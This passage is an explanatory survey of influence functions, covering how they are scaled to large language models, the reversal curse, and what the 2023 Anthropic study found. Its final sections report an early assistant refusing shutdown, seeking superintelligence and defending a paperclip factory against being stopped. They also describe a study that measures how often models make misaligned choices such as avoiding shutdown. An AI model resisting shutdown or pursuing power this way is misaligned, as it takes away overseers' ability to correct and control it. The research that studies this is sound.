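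Some of the agreement with the PBRF follows from its construction, because Bae and colleagues built the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training into it. Only linearization and solver error could still cause a mismatch. Any first-order estimate must also approach the true response as ε shrinks. The experiments also showed that the weight of one example is small enough for the linear approximation to hold in these networks, and that LiSSA solved the equations well. Before this, researchers had no good way to tell whether a poor result came from the solver or from the formula. Grosse and colleagues later used the PBRF to check EK-FAC.

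Whether the PBRF is useful depends on what the user wants to know. A developer deciding whether to leave a data source out of the next training run needs to know how a model trained from scratch without it would behave, and for ResNet-20 the influence estimates had almost no correlation with that. A researcher studying one finished model might prefer the PBRF, because a new run could produce a different model for unrelated reasons. But a high influence score would not justify the claim that the model would never have given its answer without a particular training passage.

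Bae and colleagues argue that common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require predicting the effect of retraining exactly. They corrupted some MNIST labels and found that both the PBRF and influence functions helped locate the corrupted ones. This supports their argument for one task, where a useful ranking is enough.

A fairer retraining test trains the model twice from its existing parameters, once with all the data and once without the chosen example. Taking the difference between the two results cancels most of the effect of training for longer. For the multilayer network on MNIST, the correlation with influence estimates (here computed with the ordinary Hessian) rose from 0.21 for warm-start retraining to 0.73 for this test. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, it rose from 0.44 to 0.92. Influence functions can therefore predict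 some real effects of removing data, provided the comparison starts from the same trained model and accounts for the model's unfinished training.

### Retraining gives a different model each time

Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Comparing one run that includes an example with one that leaves it out therefore mixes the example's effect with this variation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how deleting training data changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

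They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose deleting an example raises the average test loss by 0.002, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. It would take about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even a method that predicts the average change perfectly would therefore likely show a low correlation with results from single runs. In their experiments, common attribution methods approximated the distribution after a deletion well.

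An example can also affect the distribution of predictions across training runs without moving the average much. In an artificial regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the point next to it changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A score based on the average would not reflect that added variation.

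Their framework also leads to a new derivation of influence functions that does not require a single minimum. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and tracks how sensitive the parameters are to the weight on z. If each step uses all the data and has size η, the sensitivity r to lowering that weight changes as follows:

*rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + η∇L(z, θₜ)*

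Each training step adds a contribution from z to r, while the curvature of the loss shrinks earlier contributions. If the parameters converge, r stops changing when Hr = ∇L(z), so r = H⁻¹∇L(z). This recursion has the same form as LiSSA's, so in a sense training carries out the influence calculation.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for training on random batches. They assume that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that the parameters settle quickly enough at a local minimum, and that the example's gradient does not point along flat directions. Under these assumptions, the sensitivity converges to the influence function plus a component along the flat directions, which the formula ignores. In a test on data about concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training, and the ignored component barely affected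 the predictions.

This is a better justification for using influence functions on networks than the classical one, but it still requires training to converge, which large models often don't do. It also concerns a derivative, which can differ from the effect of deleting a training point. In the example with two weights, the derivative was zero in every run, yet deleting the point changed the prediction from 3 to 1.

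### Groups of examples

Deleting many examples at once produces a change that is easier to distinguish from random variation, but it also moves the model further from the point where the approximation holds. Basu and colleagues show that the second-order part of a group's effect grows with the square of the group's share of the data, so it is negligible for one example among thousands but can be large for half the dataset. Bae and colleagues saw linearization error rise sharply as they removed larger fractions of the training data.

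Near-copies of the same text are an important case for language models. Suppose a linear regression dataset contains 40 identical cases, each with a leverage of 0.02. Deleting one has about 1.02 times its estimated effect, but deleting all 40, which have a combined leverage of 0.8, has five times the sum of their individual estimates. Koh and colleagues proved that this sum tends to be too small for copies of one example, and that stronger regularization limits the shortfall.

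The sums can still be useful for comparing sources of data. Koh and colleagues applied them to a dataset of text about chemicals and diseases that automatic rules had labelled. A rule's influence depended on how many examples it had labelled but not on its accuracy. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, however, a worker's influence did not correlate with the number of examples they had contributed. Both analyses used logistic regression, where influence estimates are most reliable.

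A sum near zero can also result from large effects that cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show that the standard estimate for a group is the average of its members' individual responses, scaled up to the group's size. They measure how much the members' scores vary around this average. In the three models they tested, the estimate tended to have larger errors for groups with more variation.

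To improve the estimate, Choi and colleagues divide the group into two clusters and adjust the size of each cluster's contribution. This accounts for the curvature that disappears when the group is removed, as the leverage correction does in regression. A single adjustment for the whole group improved on the standard estimate in all three models, and using two clusters improved it further. For a classifier of dogs and fish with 30% of the data removed, R², a measure of how closely predictions match actual values, was 0.891 with the single adjustment and 0.945 with two clusters. For a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed, the figures were 0.965 and 0.975. The actual values in these tests came from the PBRF, so the gains show that the method approximates the PBRF more accurately, but not whether it predicts retraining any better.

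## Running influence functions on a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with about 300 million parameters. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, reached that size by replacing LiSSA with Arnoldi iteration, a standard way to find the directions in which a matrix has its largest values. They found a small set of steeply curved directions once, from a random sample of the data, and ignored the other directions. Influence calculations then ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than with LiSSA.

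The drawback of this method is that it discards the flattest directions, where the inverse of the curvature matrix is largest. Schioppa and colleagues argued in its defense that training mostly moves the parameters along steep directions, and that estimates along flat ones are the noisiest. EK-FAC keeps every direction and approximates the curvature along each.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest was more than 170 times the size of the earlier record. They first fitted EK-FAC to each model, which takes a lot of computation but happens only once. For each query, they computed the gradient of the completion's log-probability given the prompt, and multiplied it by the inverse curvature. In the shutdown example, the assistant's refusal is the completion, and the user's request serves only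 as context. They then scored each 512-token candidate training passage by taking the dot product of its gradient with this result, and looked at the passages with the highest scores.

### Fitting EK-FAC to a transformer

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights and treated all other parameters as fixed. MLP weights make up most of a transformer, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. But the scores leave out any effect a training passage had through the attention layers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, estimated the size of this omission in a small language model, where attention weights were 25% of the parameters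 they analysed and contributed 14.5% of the influence.

The curvature estimate requires labels sampled from the language model. To get them, one feeds in real text and, at each position, draws a next token from the model's predicted probabilities. The drawn tokens serve as the labels even though they usually differ from the ones in the text. The loss must be summed over tokens, not averaged, for the Fisher matrix to equal the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Sampling adds some noise. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably for this reason.

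K-FAC originally assumed that each example contributes a single outer product to a layer's gradient. In a transformer, the same weights process every token, so the gradient for a passage is a sum with one term per token:

*V = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ*

Here aₜ is the layer's input at token t, and gₜ is the gradient with respect to its output there. The curvature depends on how the terms for different tokens are correlated. Suppose each of 512 tokens contributes a term along some direction, with a mean of zero and a mean square of 1. The mean square of their sum is 512 if the terms are independent and 262,144 if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expected directions related to grammar to be closer to the independent case and directions related to a passage's topic to be closer to the identical one, so no single scaling factor could be right for both.

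They dealt with this by fitting the matrices A and S as if the tokens were independent, finding the eigenvectors, and then measuring the curvature along each eigenvector with the complete gradient, summed over tokens. These measurements are right on average however strongly the tokens are correlated. K-FAC alone has no such step, so here the eigenvalue correction refines the estimate and also accounts for correlations between tokens. As before, it doesn't correct errors in the eigenvectors.

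Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of the average curvature measured in that layer. The same push can then move the parameters at most 11 times as far along a completely flat direction as along one of average curvature.

### Memory

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors, with M² and P² entries, and a table of MP curvatures. Compared with the layer's own MP weights, the extra memory is

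*(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1*

For a square layer this is 3. MLP layers are usually four times as wide on one side as on the other, which gives 4 + 0.25 + 1 = 5.25. If MLPs hold two-thirds of the parameters, as they usually do, EK-FAC for a 52-billion-parameter model has to store about 180 billion numbers.

To save memory on their largest model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each and zeroed the entries that link different blocks. This halves the memory for the eigenvectors, so by the formula above the overhead falls from 5.25 to about 3.1. On the 810-million-parameter model, this approximation gave scores close to those from full EK-FAC.

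### The cost of the training gradients

With EK-FAC, most of the computation goes into the gradients of the candidate passages. Searching the whole pretraining corpus requires a gradient for every passage, which would cost millions of dollars, about as much as pretraining. The simplest implementation would recompute these gradients for every query.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation. One was to filter the passages with TF-IDF, an old method from search engines. It scores each passage by the tokens it shares with the query, with rarer tokens counting more. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring passages for each query and computed influence only for those.

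The filter biases the results because it removes any passage that expresses a related idea in different words, so a study of whether models generalize abstractly cannot rely on it. It also makes queries hard to compare, since two queries might have different influential passages only because the filter selected different candidates. Bao and colleagues instead chose candidates whose meaning was similar to the query's, which avoids the dependence on exact words but still excludes influential passages that do not resemble the query.

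The other method, query batching, avoids filtering. A training passage's gradient does not depend on the query, so query batching computes it once, compares it with many queries, and then discards it. Keeping all the query gradients in memory is difficult, since each has one entry for every weight under study. Storing them on disk would not help, because loading a gradient of that size takes longer than computing it.

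Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query gradients. A layer's gradient for a query is a sum of one outer product per token, so its rank (the number of outer products needed to build it) is at most the number of tokens. Multiplying by K-FAC's inverse without damping would preserve the rank, but EK-FAC generally raises it because it divides each entry by its own curvature. Keeping only the best 32 outer products for each layer still caused negligible error in the final scores. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this replaces 67.1 million numbers with about 655,000. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory and can share one pass through the training data.

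A single pass still covered only a fraction of the corpus. To decide how many passages to search, Grosse and colleagues scored about 5 million unfiltered ones and fitted a curve to the highest scores. They extrapolated from it to estimate how many random passages they would need to find ten that scored as high as the ten best from the keyword filter. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million in their later experiments. They therefore probably found many strongly influential passages, but they could easily have missed the most influential ones in the corpus.

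### Splitting a score by layer and by token

Each layer contributes one term to a passage's score, and that term splits into one part per token because the passage's gradient is a sum over tokens. These parts form a table with a row for each layer and a column for each token, and the entries add up to the total score.

Grosse and colleagues averaged the layer totals over the 500 most influential passages for each of 50 queries and found that influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest. Many earlier studies computed influence only through a network's last layer, an approach that would miss nearly all of the influence in this model.

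The token totals help find the relevant sentence or paragraph in a long passage, but they can mislead anyone who reads them word by word. A language model uses each token to predict the next one, so the highlighted token is the one before the token that mattered. If a passage is influential because it contains "President George Washington", the map highlights "President", where the model predicts "George".

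Attention causes a less obvious problem. A layer's input at one position includes information from the tokens before it, and the gradient there includes information from the tokens after it. If attention layers gather the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may appear influential. For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the map for the top passage strongly highlighted the word "of". Grosse and colleagues also learned little from the signs of individual tokens' values.

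They tried two alternatives that estimate what would happen if a token were missing. One removes the token from the loss, so that the model no longer learns to predict it. The other shrinks the token's representation in the input, so that the model learns less from it as context. With these methods, the strongest effects in the water example came from "hydrogen" as a predicted token and "water" as an input.

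A single extra run of the model is enough to calculate the effect of every predicted token in a passage, without computing a separate gradient for each. This involves moving the model's parameters a tiny distance in the direction given by the query's gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature. The passage is then run through the original and altered models to compare the log-probability of each token. If a token becomes more likely, training on it would make the query's completion more likely too.

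Grosse and colleagues also used the token totals to filter their results, because passages whose influence came from very few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query. To measure this concentration, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token values by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all the influence falls on one token, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 if three do. They marked passages above two-thirds as spurious and usually left them out of their examples, though they did not know whether these passages reflected an error in the calculation or a real effect. Because of this filtering, the examples they show are somewhat more sensible than the raw ranking.

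### Checking the estimates

Retraining to test the scores directly would have taken too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues compared them with the PBRF. They first used small networks, for which they could compute the PBRF accurately. They trained these on two regression datasets, about concrete and the energy efficiency of buildings, and three image datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of ten test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples with EK-FAC, with LiSSA, and with a plain product of gradients that ignores curvature.

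They then repeated the comparison on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, including the shutdown request. At this size they could only approximate the PBRF, by running an optimizer for many steps.

On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than the plain product did, and EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA. Over several queries, EK-FAC took at most a tenth as long as LiSSA, even counting the time to fit the curvature. Its top passages also looked more relevant than the plain product's. In a search of 100,000 passages for a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index", compared with 10 of the plain product's. For the shutdown query, the plain product ranked instructions for a craft project first.

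Bao and colleagues measured accuracy and running time on a much smaller language model, with about 1.6 million MLP and attention weights. They scored 500 training passages for each of ten queries. They used conjugate gradients as the reference instead of the PBRF.

| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Preparation, once per model | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | reference | none | 15 minutes |
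| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.52 | 68 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Plain product of gradients | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.07 | 201 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

By these figures, EK-FAC takes less total time than LiSSA from the first query and less than conjugate gradients from the fifth. The very low correlation for Arnoldi iteration suggests that the flat directions it discards matter, at least in this model. A correlation of 0.61 still leaves considerable disagreement about the ranking. Some of that disagreement may come from the reference, since LiSSA approximates the same inverse product and correlated with it even less.

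None of these comparisons involved the 52-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues also expected their scores to miss changes that require several weight matrices to develop together, such as the formation of complex circuits, because the Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters.

### Attributing a fine-tuned model's answers to pretraining text

The 2023 study examined pretrained models, while most people use models that have gone through further training, or fine-tuning. One could compute all the gradients on the fine-tuned model, but this fails if fine-tuning replaced the output layer, as it does when a developer turns a language model into a classifier. Bao and colleagues derived a formula that connects the two stages. Apart from sign and scale, the influence of a pretraining passage z on a fine-tuned model's answer is

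*∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)*

The subscripts pt and ft stand for the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and f measures the answer. From right to left, the formula estimates how z shifts the pretrained parameters, how much of that shift survives fine-tuning, and how the surviving shift affects the answer. All of the shift survives in directions where the fine-tuning loss is flat, but only a tenth survives where the loss has a curvature of 9α.

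The derivation assumes that fine-tuning includes a penalty of strength α for moving away from the pretrained parameters. Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. To support the assumption, Bao and colleagues compared two pairs of models and found that the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weight vectors was at most 8% of the pretrained vector's length. This does not establish that the fine-tuned models would respond to a different starting point in the way the penalty implies. Grosse and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning is harder to analyse because many parameter settings fit the fine-tuning data, and the one reached depends on the optimizer.

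One test with a 560-million-parameter model compared how reliably different methods found sentences stating the fact needed to answer a question. The two-stage formula did better than the single-stage version or a keyword search when damping was very small, but little better than a plain product of gradients when damping was larger. Even the best results were far from perfect. A highly influential text can also contradict the answer it is supposed to explain. When a model with about 3 billion parameters answered that fortune cookies originated in China, the most influential Wikipedia article stated that they are not a tradition there and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the 19th century.

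Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a simpler assumption. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and took the queries' gradients from the fine-tuned versions and everything else from the pretrained ones. This replaces the fine-tuning term in the formula with the identity matrix, as if every shift in the pretrained parameters carried through equally. For the larger model, they estimated about 320 billion numbers for EK-FAC from 100,000 documents. Computing gradients for the 5 million documents they searched was still the slowest part. They could make only one pass through those documents, which limited the study to about 80 queries per model.

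### Software libraries and the largest runs

Ruis and colleagues based their code on Kronfluence, an open-source library for influence functions with K-FAC and EK-FAC. On a small model, their scores correlated with the library's at more than 0.99. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used Kronfluence, mostly with its default settings, to compute EK-FAC scores for MLP layers. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe Kronfluence in *Bergson* as suitable for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

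Bergson, their own library, offers EK-FAC alongside several other attribution methods and can save training gradients to disk for later queries. Grosse and colleagues had ruled this out for full gradients, but storing compressed gradients is practical. Gradients are often compressed by random projection, which multiplies a gradient by random matrices to produce a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving its inner products with other gradients. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, reducing each side to 64 shrinks the gradient from 67.1 million numbers to 4,096.

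*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used projection to score an 8-billion-parameter model's entire training set, 365 million passages from the web, without a keyword filter. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that such compression would work well, because multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important, so a short list of numbers has to leave out a lot.

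Compressing gradients may also change which curvature approximation is worth using. *Under the Influence* used Bergson to score 5 million sentences for small language models. It left out EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction because the correction required another pass through the data and did not clearly improve attribution. The gradients were compressed, so this finding may not apply to full ones.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library that was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor in the paper's tests. Part of the gain comes from choosing, for each layer and operation, whether to build the full gradient or keep the lists a and g from which it can be computed. For a passage of 512 tokens and the layer described above, the lists contain about a sixth as many numbers as the full gradient. But comparing two gradients using the lists requires comparing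 every token of one passage with every token of the other, so the full gradient can be faster for long passages. The choice does not affect the scores. For curvature-based methods, some of the library's speed advantage over Kronfluence and Bergson comes from projection, which makes the curvature matrices smaller.

The table compares the largest runs on language models.

| Run | Parameters in largest model | Training text scored | Compression |
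|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | at least 10 million passages, about 5 billion tokens | query gradients only |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million documents, 2.5 billion tokens | query gradients only |
| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* | 8 billion | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | all gradients |
| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | 512 passages, about 260,000 tokens | all gradients |

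The 110-billion-parameter run, on four graphics processors, tested speed and memory use and did not search for the sources of an answer. It scored about 1/20,000 as many passages as the 2023 study.

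## What the 2023 study found about language models

Grosse and colleagues present results for 29 queries. Some complete a simple fact or a famous quotation, and others involve word problems, code, translation, or an assistant talking about itself. Even the largest of the four models they studied was far smaller than the best models of 2023. All four are private, so outside researchers can check the findings only on other models.

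### How many passages matter

If a passage scores 1, adding one more copy of it to the training data should raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, making the completion about 2.7 times as likely. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores in the 52-billion-parameter model for eight queries. No passage scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an 11% increase in probability.

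Learning to give an answer takes a much larger change than this. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a 60-token answer a log-probability of about −650, while one that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would give it about −42. A great many passages must have contributed to that difference.

The scores were still very uneven. For most queries, the top 500 scores among about 5 million passages roughly followed a power law, meaning that each time the score threshold doubles, the number of passages above it falls by the same factor. If 400 passages score above 0.01 and 160 score above 0.02, about 64 should score above 0.04. A statistical test rejected this pattern for two of the eight queries. Ruis and colleagues later found power laws at the top of their own rankings.

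In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That is a large share, but 1% of several million passages is tens of thousands of texts. The percentages are rough because they leave out negative scores. If many of the small scores are noise that would otherwise cancel out, counting only the positive ones inflates the total and understates the importance of the top 1%.

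These results make it unlikely that the model was copying a handful of texts. If it were, a few near-copies of the answer should score far above the rest. Grosse and colleagues also looked for near-copies among the passages that shared the most words with the query. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of the model copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph.

The researchers also checked that the method could detect copying, using six well-known passages that the model could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. The 100 most influential passages for these queries all contained nearly identical text. But the top match for Tolstoy's sentence scored only 0.009, probably because the model had seen the sentence so often that one more copy would make little difference. Low scores therefore suggest that an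 output does not depend on a few texts, but the model could still have memorized a text that recurs thousands of times. Finding no near-copies among the most influential passages is evidence against such memorization, but it does not rule out subtler forms.

Scores in the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, could be much higher. For a word problem about a babysitter's pay, the top passage, which was about a German politician, scored 9.9. Taken literally, that score means that one more copy of the passage would make the solution about 20,000 times as likely. This is implausible, so the score probably reflects an error in the estimate.

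### From shared words to shared themes

The most consistent finding was that influential passages usually shared words with the query in the smallest model, while in the largest model they shared its subject or theme. The table gives examples that Grosse and colleagues chose from the high-ranking passages.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to be shut down | Anglican churches in colonial America "existing under their own authority" | Hal, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's science fiction, seems lonely as the crew prepares to leave |
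| The assistant refuses to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness, calling this "a race to the bottom" | A comment about parody and misinformation that contains the same phrase | Advice on designing a cleaning robot's goals so that it does no damage |
| A joke answer names Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister and mentions the band Nickelback | Nickelback's Grammy nomination | A satire about Brexit |
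| A word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit over clips meant to stop a lift from falling | A puzzle about average numbers of friends |
| A binary search program with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in another language |

Another top passage for the shutdown query in the largest model describes a man close to death in a desert. Like the assistant's refusal, it is about wanting to survive, though it doesn't mention AI and shares few words with the refusal. Simple facts were an exception to the trend. For the inflation query, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer, the Consumer Price Index.

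Selected examples can make a method look better than it is, so the fuller rankings are useful. Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to summarize the six most influential passages for each of seven queries in three of the models. These included passages the researchers had marked as spurious because almost all their influence fell on a few tokens. The workers found most of the passages relevant. However, they were asked how the passages had influenced the chatbot, which may have encouraged them to look for connections. The study reports no comparison with random passages.

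The summaries support the trend for the babysitting problem. The workers called five of the smallest model's six passages unrelated, and one worker could connect the sixth, a piece of web code, only by its dollar signs. Four of the largest model's six passages contained mathematical problems. But the trend is reversed for the query about the first American president. According to the workers' notes, four of the smallest model's six passages mention George Washington, compared with only two of the largest model's, whose top passage was about the television series *Doctor Who*. The move towards shared themes is therefore a tendency that doesn't hold for every query, and the unfiltered rankings are noisy.

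Scale also affected influence between languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the same passages' influence on the translations. That influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. This test covered only two queries, but Ruis and colleagues found a similar effect in other models. When an influential document contained the answer to a factual question, it was often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese.

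Ruis and colleagues also studied mathematics more systematically, with 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each of their two models. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Less influential documents in the sample did contain answers to many of the reasoning steps.

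The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to demonstrate a method. Of 20 questions about the slope of a line, 16 had code or formulas for calculating slopes among their 100 most influential documents in the smaller model, and all 20 did in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

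The work of Ruis and colleagues supports the 2023 finding that larger models draw on solutions to related problems, though only for simple mathematics. They searched only a small part of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They thought this unlikely because the arithmetic was so basic.

### Differences between layers

On average, influence was spread evenly across the largest model's layers, but the distribution varied with the type of text. For famous quotations and simple facts, most of the influence came through the upper layers, nearest the output. For mathematics, code and translation, it came mainly through the middle layers. The middle layers also mattered most when the assistant played a role, though the lower and upper layers contributed too.

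Grosse and colleagues then re-ranked the 10,000 most influential passages for some queries, counting influence through only a third of the layers at a time. For the inflation query, the top passages for the upper and lower thirds both named the Consumer Price Index. The top passage for the middle third discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending without naming the index. In another query, the assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". The top passage for the upper third was a business text containing that phrase, and the top passage for the middle third was an essay on why a machine might disable its off switch.

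This fits the idea that the middle layers deal more with meaning and the outer layers deal more with particular words. The smallest model had a similar but less consistent pattern, with no clear division for mathematics and code. The evidence comes only from the MLP weights of one family of models.

### Word order and the reversal curse

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote passages about invented facts, for example that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They calculated how much each passage would influence a query that gave the office and asked for the name, without training a model on the passages.

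Rewording a passage about an invented officeholder made little difference to its influence as long as the office came before the name and the meaning stayed the same. Leaving out the name reduced the influence to almost zero. Putting the name first reduced it sharply, and deleting the office from the reversed passage had essentially no further effect, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from its connection with the office. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same result.

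Order also mattered for translation. When the query was a translation from English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential passages had English text followed by Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the languages reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, the score falls by only a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text alone scores about 0.020, and subtracting this from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, which is close to a factor of ten.

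They suggest that this happens because a model processes the preceding words in its lower layers and computes the details of its next prediction in its upper layers. Training on a passage that begins with Washington's name changes how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers predict the office. The query depends on how the lower layers represent the office and how the upper layers predict the name. These involve different weights, so training on one order does not directly improve predictions in the other.

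Influence functions describe only small changes around a finished model, so actual training might still connect the two directions in some other way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, on facts about fictitious people, using 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest model could name the person from the description in 96.7% of tests. When the name came first, it never could, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

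Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts in both orders. But models could reverse a fact that appeared in their prompt, so the problem is in what they learn from training text. Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33%. This comparison is less conclusive because GPT-4's training data are secret, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information.

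Berglund and colleagues used artificial sentences and fine-tuning, while Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models but relied on a series of approximations. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li independently found the same failure in models they trained from scratch. Because such different methods gave the same result, sensitivity to word order is the best-supported finding of the 2023 study.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain that it persists even with trillions of training tokens because many facts appear only rarely. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines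 models that are less affected because they learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for ordinary left-to-right models and proves that, in a simplified model, training on facts in one order leaves the weights needed for the other order at zero. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that training in both directions helps, but that models seem to store the two directions separately, so even when a remedy works, the model may not have learned a single fact that it can use both ways. The 2023 finding therefore still holds for ordinary training on facts that appear in only one order, but it is not a limit on all language models.

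### Role-play: imitation or planning

In three of the queries, an early assistant behaved like an AI whose goals conflict with people's. In one, it refused to be shut down, and in another, it said it wanted to become superintelligent. In the third, it gave a plan for making paperclips that included defending the factory against attempts to stop production and continuing until resources ran out. This plan resembles the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal at humanity's expense.

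In the largest model, the influential passages for the shutdown query were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things, often with a desire to survive. For the other two queries, almost all were articles about catastrophic risks from AI, many about the paperclip scenario. In the smallest model, a top passage for the paperclip query was just the word "paper" repeated many times.

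Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was probably imitating AI characters and following descriptions of how such AIs behave. If the assistant had worked out for itself that a shutdown would interfere with its goals, they would have expected some of the influential passages to be about complex plans, and they saw none. They called this only weak evidence against planning, because an ability to plan might come from so many texts that no single one stands out.

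The evidence is weak for other reasons too. Even a model that planned would have to learn about paperclip factories and AI risk from its training data, so texts on those subjects could score highly whether or not the model was planning. Ruis and colleagues' results also suggest that planning would be hard to trace, because individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the information in the answer. Influence functions can also miss abilities that require several weight matrices to develop together, and planning might be one of them.

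The paperclip prompt included a request to think like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent", which makes imitation more plausible. But the scores came from pretrained models smaller than the assistant, and the search covered only part of their training data. Because the influential passages changed so much with model size, Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

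A more direct test is to change the training data and measure the effect on behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations, behaving badly in one version and well in the other. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, with separate columns for scenarios the synthetic documents did and did not cover.

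| Training text about AI | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made misaligned choices less common, so such text causes some of them, which supports the imitation reading. Adding documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect, limited to the scenarios they covered. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, even on scenarios they did not cover. This difference persisted after further training as an assistant. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text.

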